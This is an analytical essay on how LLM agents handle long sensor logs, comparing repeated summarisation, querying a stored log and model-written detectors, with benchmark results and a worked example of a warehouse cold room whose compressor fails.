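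Many agents store the full transcript but continue from the summary, because rereading everything is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of Claude Fable 5 summarizing an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens. Producing a new summary for each question would cost about $13 each time, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes.

Small losses compound when a log is summarised repeatedly. If a detail has probability p of surviving each round, and the rounds are independent, it survives n rounds with probability pⁿ. A summariser that keeps 90% of details each night will therefore keep only about 11% of those from day 1 by the end of the third week (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). An explanation that needs two separate details from day 1 has only a 1.2% chance of having both. A detail from day 11 goes through 11 rounds and has a 31% chance of surviving. The oldest details are the most likely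 to be lost, and a model needs them as a baseline to detect slow drift.

To keep a detail from day 1 with an overall probability of 0.9, the summariser would have to preserve it with probability 0.995 each night. That may be possible for details that software can recognise as important. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), 134 compactions kept every exact string on the list of critical ones, including in a session with seven consecutive compactions. An alarm code could go on such a list, but the ordinary readings of a stuck thermometer probably would not.

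Treating rounds of summarising as independent is also a simplification. Min and Chen tracked plans and decisions that had no basis in the agent's observations, and found that 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% three summaries later. If the rounds were independent, only 0.9% would have lasted that long. Entries that survive one round may therefore be more likely to survive the next, although the summariser might also have regenerated some of them. Facts may persist at different rates from these plans and decisions.

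Colaco and Lahjouji predict that when discarded material can't be restored, an agent's error on its final task will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. They note that researchers have almost never measured repeated compaction. Satish and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a subset of 25 bug reports. Raising the compression threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens reduced the average number of compressions per attempt from 4.85 to 1.15, and Qwen's success rate with whole-history summaries rose from 50.7% to 62.7%. But the higher threshold also left the agent with more of its original history, so fewer compressions may not fully explain the improvement.

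A monitor can avoid the chain by summarising each day from the original log and keeping the 21 summaries separate, so that each detail goes through one round of summarising instead of up to 21. It would still lose whatever each daily summary omits, including small changes that only look significant next to another day's readings.

### Guesses that become facts

Summaries also add material that the original record never contained. Min and Chen collected the summarisation instructions used in 29 agent systems and found that 21 of the systems call for decisions or next steps as well as events. The summariser has to infer where the task stands and what should happen next. Once its summary replaces the history, the agent can't distinguish these inferences from observations.

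The researchers then examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, as it worked on simulated everyday tasks such as sending messages. They used an automatic judge to check whether each entry had a source in the agent's observations or in the previous summary. Of the 26,881 entries, 17.9% had no source. The unsupported share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 67.7% for tasks still to do, and 86.1% for requests that the user was supposedly waiting on. The judge was strict, so these shares are upper limits.

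Many of the unsupported entries led to failed runs. Of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, 29 failed because the agent acted on a particular summary entry. No observation supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted what the agent had observed. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had.

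An agent might have made some of these mistakes without a summary. But on a separate set of 168 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with summaries, even though the full histories peaked at only about 12,500 tokens on average. When the researchers automatically deleted unsupported entries, the share of tasks agents solved in all three attempts rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. This suggests the entries caused at least part of the harm.

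A summary of the warehouse log could go wrong in the same way. On night 9 the summariser might write "cold room warmed because the door was left open", when the log shows only that both happened. On night 10 the prompt contains this explanation but not the readings that could disprove it. If the compressor fails slowly over the following week, the model may attribute each new rise in temperature to the door. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes more generally how rewriting a history in another voice can change which points appear settled and how cautious the agent should be.

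### Summaries that vary from run to run

An operator also can't rely on a summariser to keep the same things each time. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured how four models summarise inputs of different lengths. When the input grew 48-fold, from 2,048 to 98,304 tokens, the average summary grew only about threefold, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. So the models cut the shorter inputs to about half their length and the longer ones to about 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

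A day of the warehouse log is about 3.5 times longer than the longest of these inputs. If its summary were also roughly 3,000 tokens, the compression factor would be about 115, and the summary would contain one token for every six events.

Cim and colleagues then had each model summarise the same input ten times with the same instructions. They measured variation in length as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and compared content using the average cosine similarity between summaries, which has a maximum of 1.

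| Model | Variation in length, 4,000-token input | Variation in length, 96,000-token input | Similarity, 4,000-token input | Similarity, 96,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.777 | 0.624 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.825 | 0.619 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.652 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.4% | 171.6% | 0.729 | 0.491 |

All four models became less consistent as inputs grew longer, though not at every step. Two summaries can word the same facts differently, so the similarity scores probably overstate the difference in content. The models are also well behind the best current ones. Even so, a model that keeps different events on different nights makes monitoring harder. If Tuesday's summary mentions a brief rise in temperature and Wednesday's doesn't, the technician can't tell whether the temperature stayed steady on Wednesday or the model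 left out a rise.

According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries first lose specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes LLM summaries as prone to overemphasising whatever the history repeats, whether or not it matters later. Both tendencies are especially bad for sensor logs, where nearly everything is a number, most lines are repetition and an anomaly is by definition an exception.

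### When summaries cost little, or help

Supporters of compression can reply that these are failures of poor summaries. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to summarise agents' histories. During training, the researchers hid about half the blocks of a history and had a second model reconstruct them from the summary and the remaining text. The summariser's reward increased with the accuracy of the reconstruction and included a penalty for length. The method therefore rewards keeping information in general, without reference to any particular question.

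The resulting agents performed nearly as well as those with full histories. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 59% of tasks with SumOne's summaries and 63% with its full history. On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, it scored 0.48 with summaries and 0.52 with its full history. The summaries reduced the estimated cost per task by about three quarters, from $0.286 to $0.071 on the coding tasks and from $0.170 to $0.038 on the research tasks. These estimates probably exaggerate the saving, because they leave out providers' discounts for cached (recently processed) text. In Satish and colleagues' coding tests, where cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, cutting Qwen's token use to about 60% could still leave 71% to 95% of the input cost.

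Summaries sometimes improve results. On DeepSearchQA, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.46 with SumOne and 0.38 with its full history, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.56 with SumOne and 0.54 with its full history. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in coding sessions with repeated feedback from a simulated user. Qwen3-Coder scored 28.7 with summaries and 24.4 with its full history, but gpt-oss-20b did not improve. Those summaries preserved the user's earlier instructions, which may partly explain the gain.

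It is also impossible to keep everything in the prompt once the context window is full. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, agents with compaction continued working on tasks that agents without it had to abandon when they ran out of room.

The reply therefore holds for many agent tasks but is much weaker for questions about the past. Zhang and colleagues also tested SumOne on a version of LongMemEval, the set of questions about long chat histories that Hong and colleagues used in *Context Rot*.

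| Type of question | Full history | SumOne's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Facts from one session | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Facts combined from several sessions | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Dates, order and intervals | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Facts that changed over time | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The full history did much better than the summary here, unlike in *Context Rot*, where Hong and colleagues selected the short prompts to fit each question. SumOne summarised the history without knowing the questions. Its training data came mostly from coding and web research, so a summariser trained on conversations might do better. But the largest drops were on questions about time and changing facts, which a technician also asks about when tracing a fault through a log.

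The policies that matched full context in *Beyond Token Savings* give only limited support for using summaries. Clearing old outputs worked for Qwen, but it left a record of the commands the agent had run, and an agent that needs a deleted output can often run the command again.

### What a monitor cannot rebuild

If a summary omits a line of code or a test result, a coding agent can open the file or rerun the test. Satish and colleagues suspect that this helps explain the difference between their two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, 11 of 12 compression policies lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. The researchers suggest that agents on these tasks depend more on their earlier observations and actions, which they can't recover from code. The policies also compressed more often on Terminal-Bench, which may also explain some of the difference.

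Sensor logs are an extreme version of the Terminal-Bench problem because nobody can go back and measure the cold-room temperature at 03:15 on day 9. If the operator deletes the log after summarising it, any reading the summary left out is lost unless another system recorded it.

Coding agents have two further advantages. They start with a specific task, and in *Beyond Token Savings* that task stayed in the agent's prompt word for word through every compression. A nightly check for anything unusual has no such specific goal. Failed tests also show a coding agent that something is wrong, while a monitor that misses a fault may receive no signal until the food spoils.

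Sensor logs are easier to summarize reliably than coding histories because ordinary software can calculate exact daily minimums, averages and counts from them. This avoids the unstable length and invented explanations of an LLM's summary. But someone still has to choose which figures to keep before knowing what questions they will need to answer.

Storing the original log makes most of these losses reversible if the model goes back to it. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent whose compressed history no longer included the record of a repair it had just made. The agent reread the file, found code it had no record of writing and concluded that someone else had already fixed the problem. It could still have retrieved the missing information with its ordinary tools, but nothing prompted it to check. Similarly, a monitor's summary might report that the cold room stayed at about 4 °C for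 two days. The database would still hold all 576 identical readings, but the summary would give the model no reason to fetch them.

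## The case for leaving the log outside the prompt and querying it

In the third view, the model normally works by querying the stored log. The prompt holds only the question, a description of the data and whatever the model has fetched so far. The model can send database queries, run its own code on the log, or pass parts of it to other model calls. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, distinguishes an agent's accessed state, which is in its context window at a given call, from its accessible state, which it can reach only through tools. For the warehouse, the accessible state could be all 7.3 million tokens while the accessed state stays at a few thousand.

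### One question, three queries

Suppose the warehouse keeps its log in a database table with one row per event. At the end of the three weeks, a technician asks why the cold room warmed up on day 9. The model has seen no readings yet, and its investigation might go like this:

1. It requests the cold room's highest temperature in each hour of day 9. The database returns 24 numbers, which stay near 4 °C until 02:00, start to climb in the next hour and later peak at 9 °C.
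2. It requests every reading from the room's four sensors between 02:00 and 04:00, which comes to 96 rows. The compressor's current fell to 0.1 A at 02:40, the temperature began to rise at 02:50, and the door opened at 03:10.
3. It requests the compressor's longest stop on each of the 21 days. The answer is 15 minutes on most days, 30 minutes on day 8 and 95 minutes on day 9.
4. It replies that the compressor stopped first, so the open door can't have started the warming, and that the compressor had already stopped for unusually long the day before.

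The three results contain 141 rows, or about 2,800 tokens at 20 tokens a row. Putting the room's whole day in the prompt would take 23,000 tokens and leave out the warning sign on day 8. The model also chose its second query after seeing the result of the first, which a filter that runs once before the model starts can't do.

### Agents that look for the cause of a failure

Most tests of this approach use cloud software, whose telemetry combines text logs with numerical measurements much like a sensor's. OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, has 335 failures from a bank, a telecom company and an online marketplace. For each failure, the model is given the half-hour in which it happened and has to identify one or more of the faulty component, the cause and the time. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, estimate that each half-hour contains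 roughly 2 GB of telemetry, far more than a model can read.

OpenRCA includes an agent in which a model writes and runs Python on the raw files. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study solved 11.3% of the cases. When Gopal and Krishnan ran the agent with the newer GPT-5.2, it solved 11% to 29% of the cases, depending on the system. It often left some files unopened and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected.

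Simpler agents with newer models do much better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 90 failures from eight public data sets, including OpenRCA. Each failure has between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry, a range that includes the warehouse's 362,880 events. The paper compares three ways of giving a model the data. In the first, software compresses the data into one prompt containing the measurements that changed, log extracts and other evidence. In the second, the model writes database queries. In the third, it writes its own analysis code through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table shows how often the model's first answer was the faulty component.

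| Model | Selected evidence in one prompt | Database queries | Own code (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

Querying beat the compressed evidence on every model, by 3 to 13 points in this table. It cost less than one cent per failure for Luna with Codex. These scores are higher than OpenRCA's partly because the model only had to name a component, not a reason or a time. Five published agents, whose designers had fixed part of the investigation in advance, averaged between 16% and 53%.

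One of the failures resembles a sensor that stops reporting. In an online shop, the inventory service stopped receiving requests. It raised no errors, but the shopping cart, which depended on it, began to fail. The agent using database queries first counted failed calls, which led it to the cart. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines showing that inventory had refused the cart's connections. Finally, it checked inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. A published agent identified the cart as the cause instead of inventory, because its built-in procedure had no step for reading logs.

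The agent found the silent service through the cart's error messages. A thermometer may stop reporting without causing errors elsewhere, and a query for its readings then just returns fewer rows.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent found the evidence for it. According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0 checks the steps from cause to symptom as well as the final answer, and a large share of correct answers were not supported by those steps. A technician should therefore ask to see the rows behind a diagnosis, which is easy when the model fetched them with a query.

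### Inputs of up to 11 million tokens

Cloud failures come with a short time range to search. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, developed a general method for inputs of almost any length. It works in five steps:

1. Software stores the whole input as a variable in a programming session and tells the model only its length, its first few words and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example by printing a slice or searching for a phrase.
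3. The software runs the code and shows the model a short part of whatever it prints. Longer results stay in other variables.
4. The code can also send slices of the input to another model call. Because it can do this inside a loop, a few lines of code can start thousands of calls.
5. When the code stores an answer in a variable reserved for it, the software returns that answer.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens. In one test, the model had to answer questions by combining information from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, it had to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs required the same for pairs of entries.

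| Method | 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method without further model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method with further model calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

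The warehouse log would fall within the range of the first test. In that test, an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file did slightly better than the recursive method, so most of the gain came from moving the input out of the prompt. The recursive method cost $0.99 per question on average, while having the smaller GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. The comparison with summaries is less fair because a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them.

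The extra model calls helped most on the other two tests, where each entry needs interpreting. Without them, the model sometimes had to rely on keywords. Most sensor readings are numbers that ordinary code can compare, so a warehouse monitor might need the extra calls mainly for free text such as maintenance notes.

A small replication, Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), had mixed results. It tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, the recursive method raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi's from 86.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek's 0 is misleading because the model found the answers but wrote them in the wrong format. On simple needle retrieval, both models scored 100% with the text in the prompt, but the recursive method reduced this to 85% for DeepSeek and 90% for Kimi. It also increased DeepSeek's average time from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds.

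When Wang let the further calls make their own calls, DeepSeek sometimes ignored the input. Asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A monitor could make the same mistake by describing how compressors usually fail instead of checking how this one failed. However, the OOLONG inputs in the replication were at most about 65,000 tokens long, so we can infer little from it about logs that don't fit in the context window. For shorter logs, the results suggest that a strong model may do better by reading them directly.

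### Health recordings

Sensor readings mostly lack the words that a model can search for in documents and software logs. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from UCLA and Google Research, tested 16 LLMs on recordings such as blood glucose, sleep and eye movements. It has 110 tasks and 20,226 test cases from 16 data sets, with recordings of 60 to over a million time steps. The models analysed the data files by writing Python with only a few basic packages, so they never had to read a whole recording.

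The table compares the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a naive baseline and with published models built for particular tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1. The specialised models' scores cover only 32 of the tasks, so the columns are not exactly comparable.

| Type of task | Naive baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics | 1.00 | 0.94 | – |
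| Extracting features | 1.00 | 0.82 | – |
| Locating an event | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Classifying a physical state | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Inferring facts about the person | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Filling in missing data | 0.68 | 0.85 | – |
| Forecasting | 0.59 | 0.70 | – |
| Putting recordings in order | 0.45 | 0.70 | – |
| Following change over several visits | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| All tasks | 0.61 | 0.69 | – |

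The overall gap of 0.08 understates what the model added, because the baseline's perfect scores on the first two types of task raise its total. Gemini more than doubled the baseline's score on locating an event, the task most like finding an anomaly, but remained far below the specialised models. It scored below the baseline on following change over several visits, which is closer to detecting drift.

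Li and colleagues found that the models did well when a task came with a clear threshold, such as a blood pressure of 65 for hypotension, and badly when they had to make fine distinctions without one. Giving them a second signal often didn't help, because they didn't use it or misclassified it as noise. This is a concern for the cold room, where the temperature readings can be interpreted only alongside the door and compressor data.

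Scores also tended to be lower on longer recordings, even though the models could leave them in the file. The researchers excluded six tasks that didn't fit this pattern, and longer recordings may come with harder tasks, so length may not be the cause. A model that keeps data outside the prompt still has to choose which analysis to run. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

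### Anomalies that nobody asks about

The main objection to querying is that a query finds only what someone thought to ask for. The telemetry benchmarks avoid much of this problem by giving the model the faulty period, but a nightly check starts without a known place or date. The warehouse log covers three weeks, or 1,008 half-hours, and any of the 60 sensors could have gone wrong in any of them.

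If the model queries for every cold-room temperature outside the range of 2 to 6 °C, the database correctly returns nothing from the two days when the thermometer was stuck at 4.00 °C. A query for how much each sensor varied on each day would return 1,260 numbers and reveal the fault, but only if the model generates that query or its instructions include it.

Supporters of querying can reply that a detector that needs little compute should scan the whole log first, so that the model starts from a list of suspicious places. A capable model can write the scan itself. In the inventory case, Codex's third command compared every component and measurement before and during the fault. That worked because the researchers had given it the time of the fault and a normal period for comparison.

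### Detection rules written by a model

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CodeAD*, had an LLM write the detector. The model studies a sample of past logs and produces rules as Python code, and the code then reads every new line without using the model again. The method needs logs in which someone has already marked the anomalies:

1. Software cuts the logs into windows of 20 lines and groups similar windows together.
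2. From these, it selects five normal and five abnormal windows that resemble each other.
3. The LLM compares them and writes a Python function to tell them apart.
4. Software tests the function. If it fails or fits only a few examples, perhaps because it looks for one particular network address, the LLM rewrites it.
5. The software saves the best working rule and repeats the process on windows that no rule covers yet.

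The researchers tested CodeAD with GPT-5-mini on logs from two supercomputers, BGL and Thunderbird, and from the data-processing system Hadoop. The table compares it with 3-Sigma, a simple method that uses rules engineers set in advance. Precision is the share of alarms that were real, and recall is the share of abnormal windows that the method caught.

| Log | CodeAD precision | CodeAD recall | 3-Sigma precision | 3-Sigma recall |
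|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 96.2% | 89.4% | 38.8% | 99.9% |
| Hadoop | 100% | 94.7% | 44.6% | 100% |
| Thunderbird | 99.3% | 77.5% | 19.6% | 95.1% |

CodeAD averaged 92.3% on F1, which combines precision and recall, 3.6 points above the best earlier method. Writing the rules cost about $4 per log. Running them on Hadoop's 18,442 test windows took three minutes without a graphics processor. The warehouse's three-week log would make 18,144 windows of the same size, and having a model read them once costs $58.

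CodeAD keeps its precision high by labeling any window that matches none of its rules as normal, so it misses new kinds of faults. On Thunderbird it missed more than a fifth of the abnormal windows. 3-Sigma may be better for a first sweep despite its many false alarms, because the model can check each one. At 19.6% precision, the model would examine about five windows for every real anomaly, or roughly 2,000 tokens at the warehouse's 20 tokens a line. Huang and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches.

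The method would need changes to work on sensor logs. Many of its rules match keywords, and twenty lines of the warehouse log cover only 100 seconds, which is too short to include even one reading from each of the 60 sensors. A new warehouse may also have few labeled faults to learn from.

### What the sweep misses

Wang and colleagues tested their system, EviRCA, on OpenRCA. Ordinary software compares each measurement with its normal behaviour over the day and writes a short record of anything unusual. The LLM then investigates these records with a fixed set of tools, but can't run its own code on the raw data. With two models, EviRCA solved 40.6% and 43.9% of the cases, while earlier methods with the same models solved at most 15.2%. It used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than OpenRCA's own agent.

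However, that agent is a weak baseline. In the comparison by Bi and colleagues, it averaged 43.3%, while the simple agent with database queries averaged 72.8%. The comparison did not include EviRCA, so it is unclear whether a sweep followed by restricted tools beats a good model with unrestricted access to the data.

Wang and colleagues also examined their system's failures. In 22.5% of the failed cases with a single fault, the sweep had missed the faulty component, and the model could not recover it. These misses were concentrated in the marketplace's network faults, where the faulty component was absent from the records in 89.6% of the failures. In most of the other single-fault failures, the model had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, often naming a component that showed stronger symptoms than the real cause.

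A more lenient sweep can miss less. Gopal and Krishnan used thresholds that kept at least one unusual row from the faulty component in 69 of 70 marketplace failures, but their model still solved only 17% of these. On a second installation of the marketplace, rules drawn from the first one's failures raised the score from 14.1% to 35.9%. The model therefore benefited from knowing which signs point to which fault, as well as from seeing the signs.

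Even a lenient sweep depends on someone's idea of what an anomaly looks like. EviRCA discards any measurement that hardly varies over the day, and Gopal and Krishnan exclude those that stay effectively constant. This makes sense for cloud software, where a constant measurement usually carries no information. In the warehouse, both sweeps would discard the stuck thermometer's readings for any full day it spent at 4.00 °C. EviRCA also requires an unusual value to last for several readings, so it would normally discard a single reading of 40 °C. Neither fault would be on the model's list. The operator could add a rule for thermometers that never change, but would have to think of that fault first.

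## Whether models fail to find an event or to reason from it

Suppose a model reads the cold room's log for day 9 and identifies the open door as the cause of the anomaly, although the compressor had stopped half an hour before the door opened. The model may have missed the line showing that the compressor's current fell to 0.1 A, or it may have found both that line and the door's and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

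Whether to compress a log or search it first depends on why models fail. If they mostly fail to find events, better search may be enough, and the log can stay at its full length. If they find the events but reason badly with so much other text in the prompt, the prompt has to be shortened even when it already contains everything the model needs. A wrong final answer doesn't show which failure occurred, so the most useful experiments test finding and reasoning separately on the same material.

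### What a needle test measures

*Context Rot* made the needle-retrieval test harder. The best-known version of that test, Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test from 2023, hides one sentence at different depths in texts of different lengths and measures how often the model correctly answers a question about that sentence.

A high score on a needle-in-a-haystack test shows that a model can find and copy one sentence when the question describes it. Diagnosis is harder because the technician can't describe the decisive line in advance, and usually several lines and their order matter. The test also always includes the needle in the text, so it doesn't measure whether a model notices missing data, such as when a thermometer stops reporting.

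In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues built NoLiMa, a needle test in which a model can't succeed by matching words between the question and the needle. In one example, the needle is that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. Connecting them requires the knowledge that brandade contains fish. Models found such needles less reliably as the text grew. Questions about sensor logs pose the same difficulty.

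The best models have since largely overcome this problem. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, 2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of one million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. They added a second sentence saying that brandade is a fish dish, and had models cite the lines behind each answer. Gemini 3 Flash cited the sentence about the character 99.5% of the time and the one about the dish 99.8% of the time. The much older GPT-4o cited them 71.3% and 20.9% of the time. The 20.9% may understate how often GPT-4o found the sentence about the dish, since a model that already knows what brandade is has little reason to cite a definition.

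### Reciting the evidence and still getting the answer wrong

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured both finding and reasoning on the same problems. They split each short problem into a question and all the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays by Paul Graham in between. This made the evidence as easy to find as possible, because it was in one piece and in a favourable position.

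There were four kinds of problem:

- Variable sums give the values of 50 variables and ask for the sum of three.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The evidence here included worked steps towards the solution.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
- HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. The table compares the two abilities with no essays and with 30,000 tokens of essays, about as much text as the warehouse produces in two hours.

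| Model and task | Solved, no essays | Solved, 30,000 tokens | Recited, no essays | Recited, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, variable sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, variable sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
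| Mistral 7B v0.3, GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, HumanEval | 34.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

The clearest examples of models failing to reason from information they can find are Llama's results on MMLU and Mistral's on variable sums. Llama recited the exam questions just as reliably when they were placed among the essays, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. Mistral recited 99% of the variable lists but got only 2% of the sums right. "Perfect retrieval" is too strong for some other results. Mistral's recitation on MMLU fell by more than its accuracy did, and Llama's recitation on GSM8K fell by almost as much as its accuracy, so failure to find the evidence could explain much of those accuracy losses.

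Much of the drop in accuracy occurred at shorter lengths. With 7,500 tokens of essays, about the length of half an hour of the warehouse log, Llama solved only 37% of the sums but still recited 92% of the lists.

One of the paper's examples suggests that a model can fail to solve a problem for reasons other than overlooking a fact it can recite on request. The problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, then asked for x3 after 25,000 spaces. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it concluded that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

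### Blank space and hidden text

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. In another test, they put the whitespace before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so the model couldn't use those tokens. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the evidence and the question.

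The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

| Filler | Llama, variable sums | Llama, MMLU | Mistral, variable sums | Mistral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −24.2 | −66.0 | −20.3 |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | −48.0 | −20.2 | −28.0 | −14.0 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | −20.0 | −19.4 | −17.0 | −10.1 |
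| Masked text between evidence and question | −50.0 | −21.1 | −34.0 | −11.8 |

Distraction explains part of the loss, since whitespace did less harm than essays. But masked text, which was hidden from the models, did about as much harm as whitespace in the same place. Distance also matters, because losses on the sums shrank when the evidence was beside the question. The researchers connect the remaining loss to training, which may give models too little practice at using words that are far apart. If so, better training could reduce this loss.

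This is a reason for a monitor to put the most relevant lines immediately before the question. It also suggests that removing irrelevant lines from the log works better than telling a model to ignore them. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are small and old. In addition, 30,000 tokens was close to Mistral's 32,000-token limit, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

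### Smaller and less regular losses in closed models

Du and colleagues also tested three larger models available only through their companies' services, putting whitespace between the evidence and the question. The changes below are again in percentage points at 30,000 tokens.

| Task | GPT-4o, no filler | Change | Claude, no filler | Change | Gemini 2.0, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
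| Variable sums | 100.0% | 0.0 | – | – | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | −7.0 | 95.3% | −6.0 | 83.2% | +6.2 |
| MMLU | 82.4% | −1.0 | 82.2% | −67.6 | 81.9% | −3.9 |
| HumanEval | 68.3% | −3.1 | 90.2% | −4.8 | 86.0% | −1.8 |

Claude's result for variable sums is left out here because the published scores are probably a mistake. They are identical to Claude's HumanEval scores at all four lengths. They seem to have been copied from HumanEval, because 90.2% is 148 of that benchmark's 164 problems, while every other model's scores on the sums are whole percentages. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another.

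Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, by far the largest loss in the table, and the researchers do not explain why. The prompt required a bare option number, so a change in how Claude worded its replies might have contributed. Otherwise, the closed models lost at most 7 points at this length, and Gemini improved on GSM8K.

These models sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the researchers did not measure their recitation. The evidence that reasoning fails even when the model can find all the information therefore comes only from Llama and Mistral. Larger models also lose accuracy when a prompt contains irrelevant text, as the mathematics tests in *Reasoning Shift* showed, but much less than Llama and Mistral do.

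### Reciting first and solving afterwards

If a model can find the evidence in a long prompt but can't use it well there, the evidence can be moved to a short prompt. Du and colleagues tested a two-step version of this. The model first reads the whole input and copies out the relevant passages. It then receives only those passages and the question in a new call.

On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without them. GPT-4o gained less on two tasks from RULER, a set of long-context tests, in which it answered questions about collections of documents. On the harder task, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, its score at 128,000 tokens stayed at 88.2%.

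This is a form of compression, but it has an advantage over a nightly summary because the model already has the question when it selects what to keep. In the warehouse, the model could read the cold room's 1,152 lines for day 9, copy the few dozen from around the time the temperature began to rise, and diagnose the fault from those.

The method works only if the model copies the right passages. The researchers left the open models out of the RULER comparison because copying errors made them perform worse than with the full input. In diagnosis, a model already biased toward the door as the cause may also copy the door's lines and leave out the compressor's, and its second call could not then detect the mistake.

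### Recall, state tracking and pattern learning

"Reasoning" covers several abilities, and input length doesn't affect them all in the same way. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using a long input, all of which the warehouse case requires. In recall, the answer is a fact in the text. In state tracking, the model works out the current state by applying a sequence of changes in order. In pattern learning, it infers from many examples how something usually behaves and uses that to make a prediction.

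| Ability | Example of a test | Question about the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the value stored under a given key | What did the cold-room thermometer record at 03:15 on day 9? |
| State tracking | Say which cups hold three balls after many swaps | Staff have swapped thermometers between rooms several times. Which one is in the cold room now? |
| Pattern learning | Predict a chess player's next move from past games | How does the compressor normally behave after the door opens, and was last night different? |

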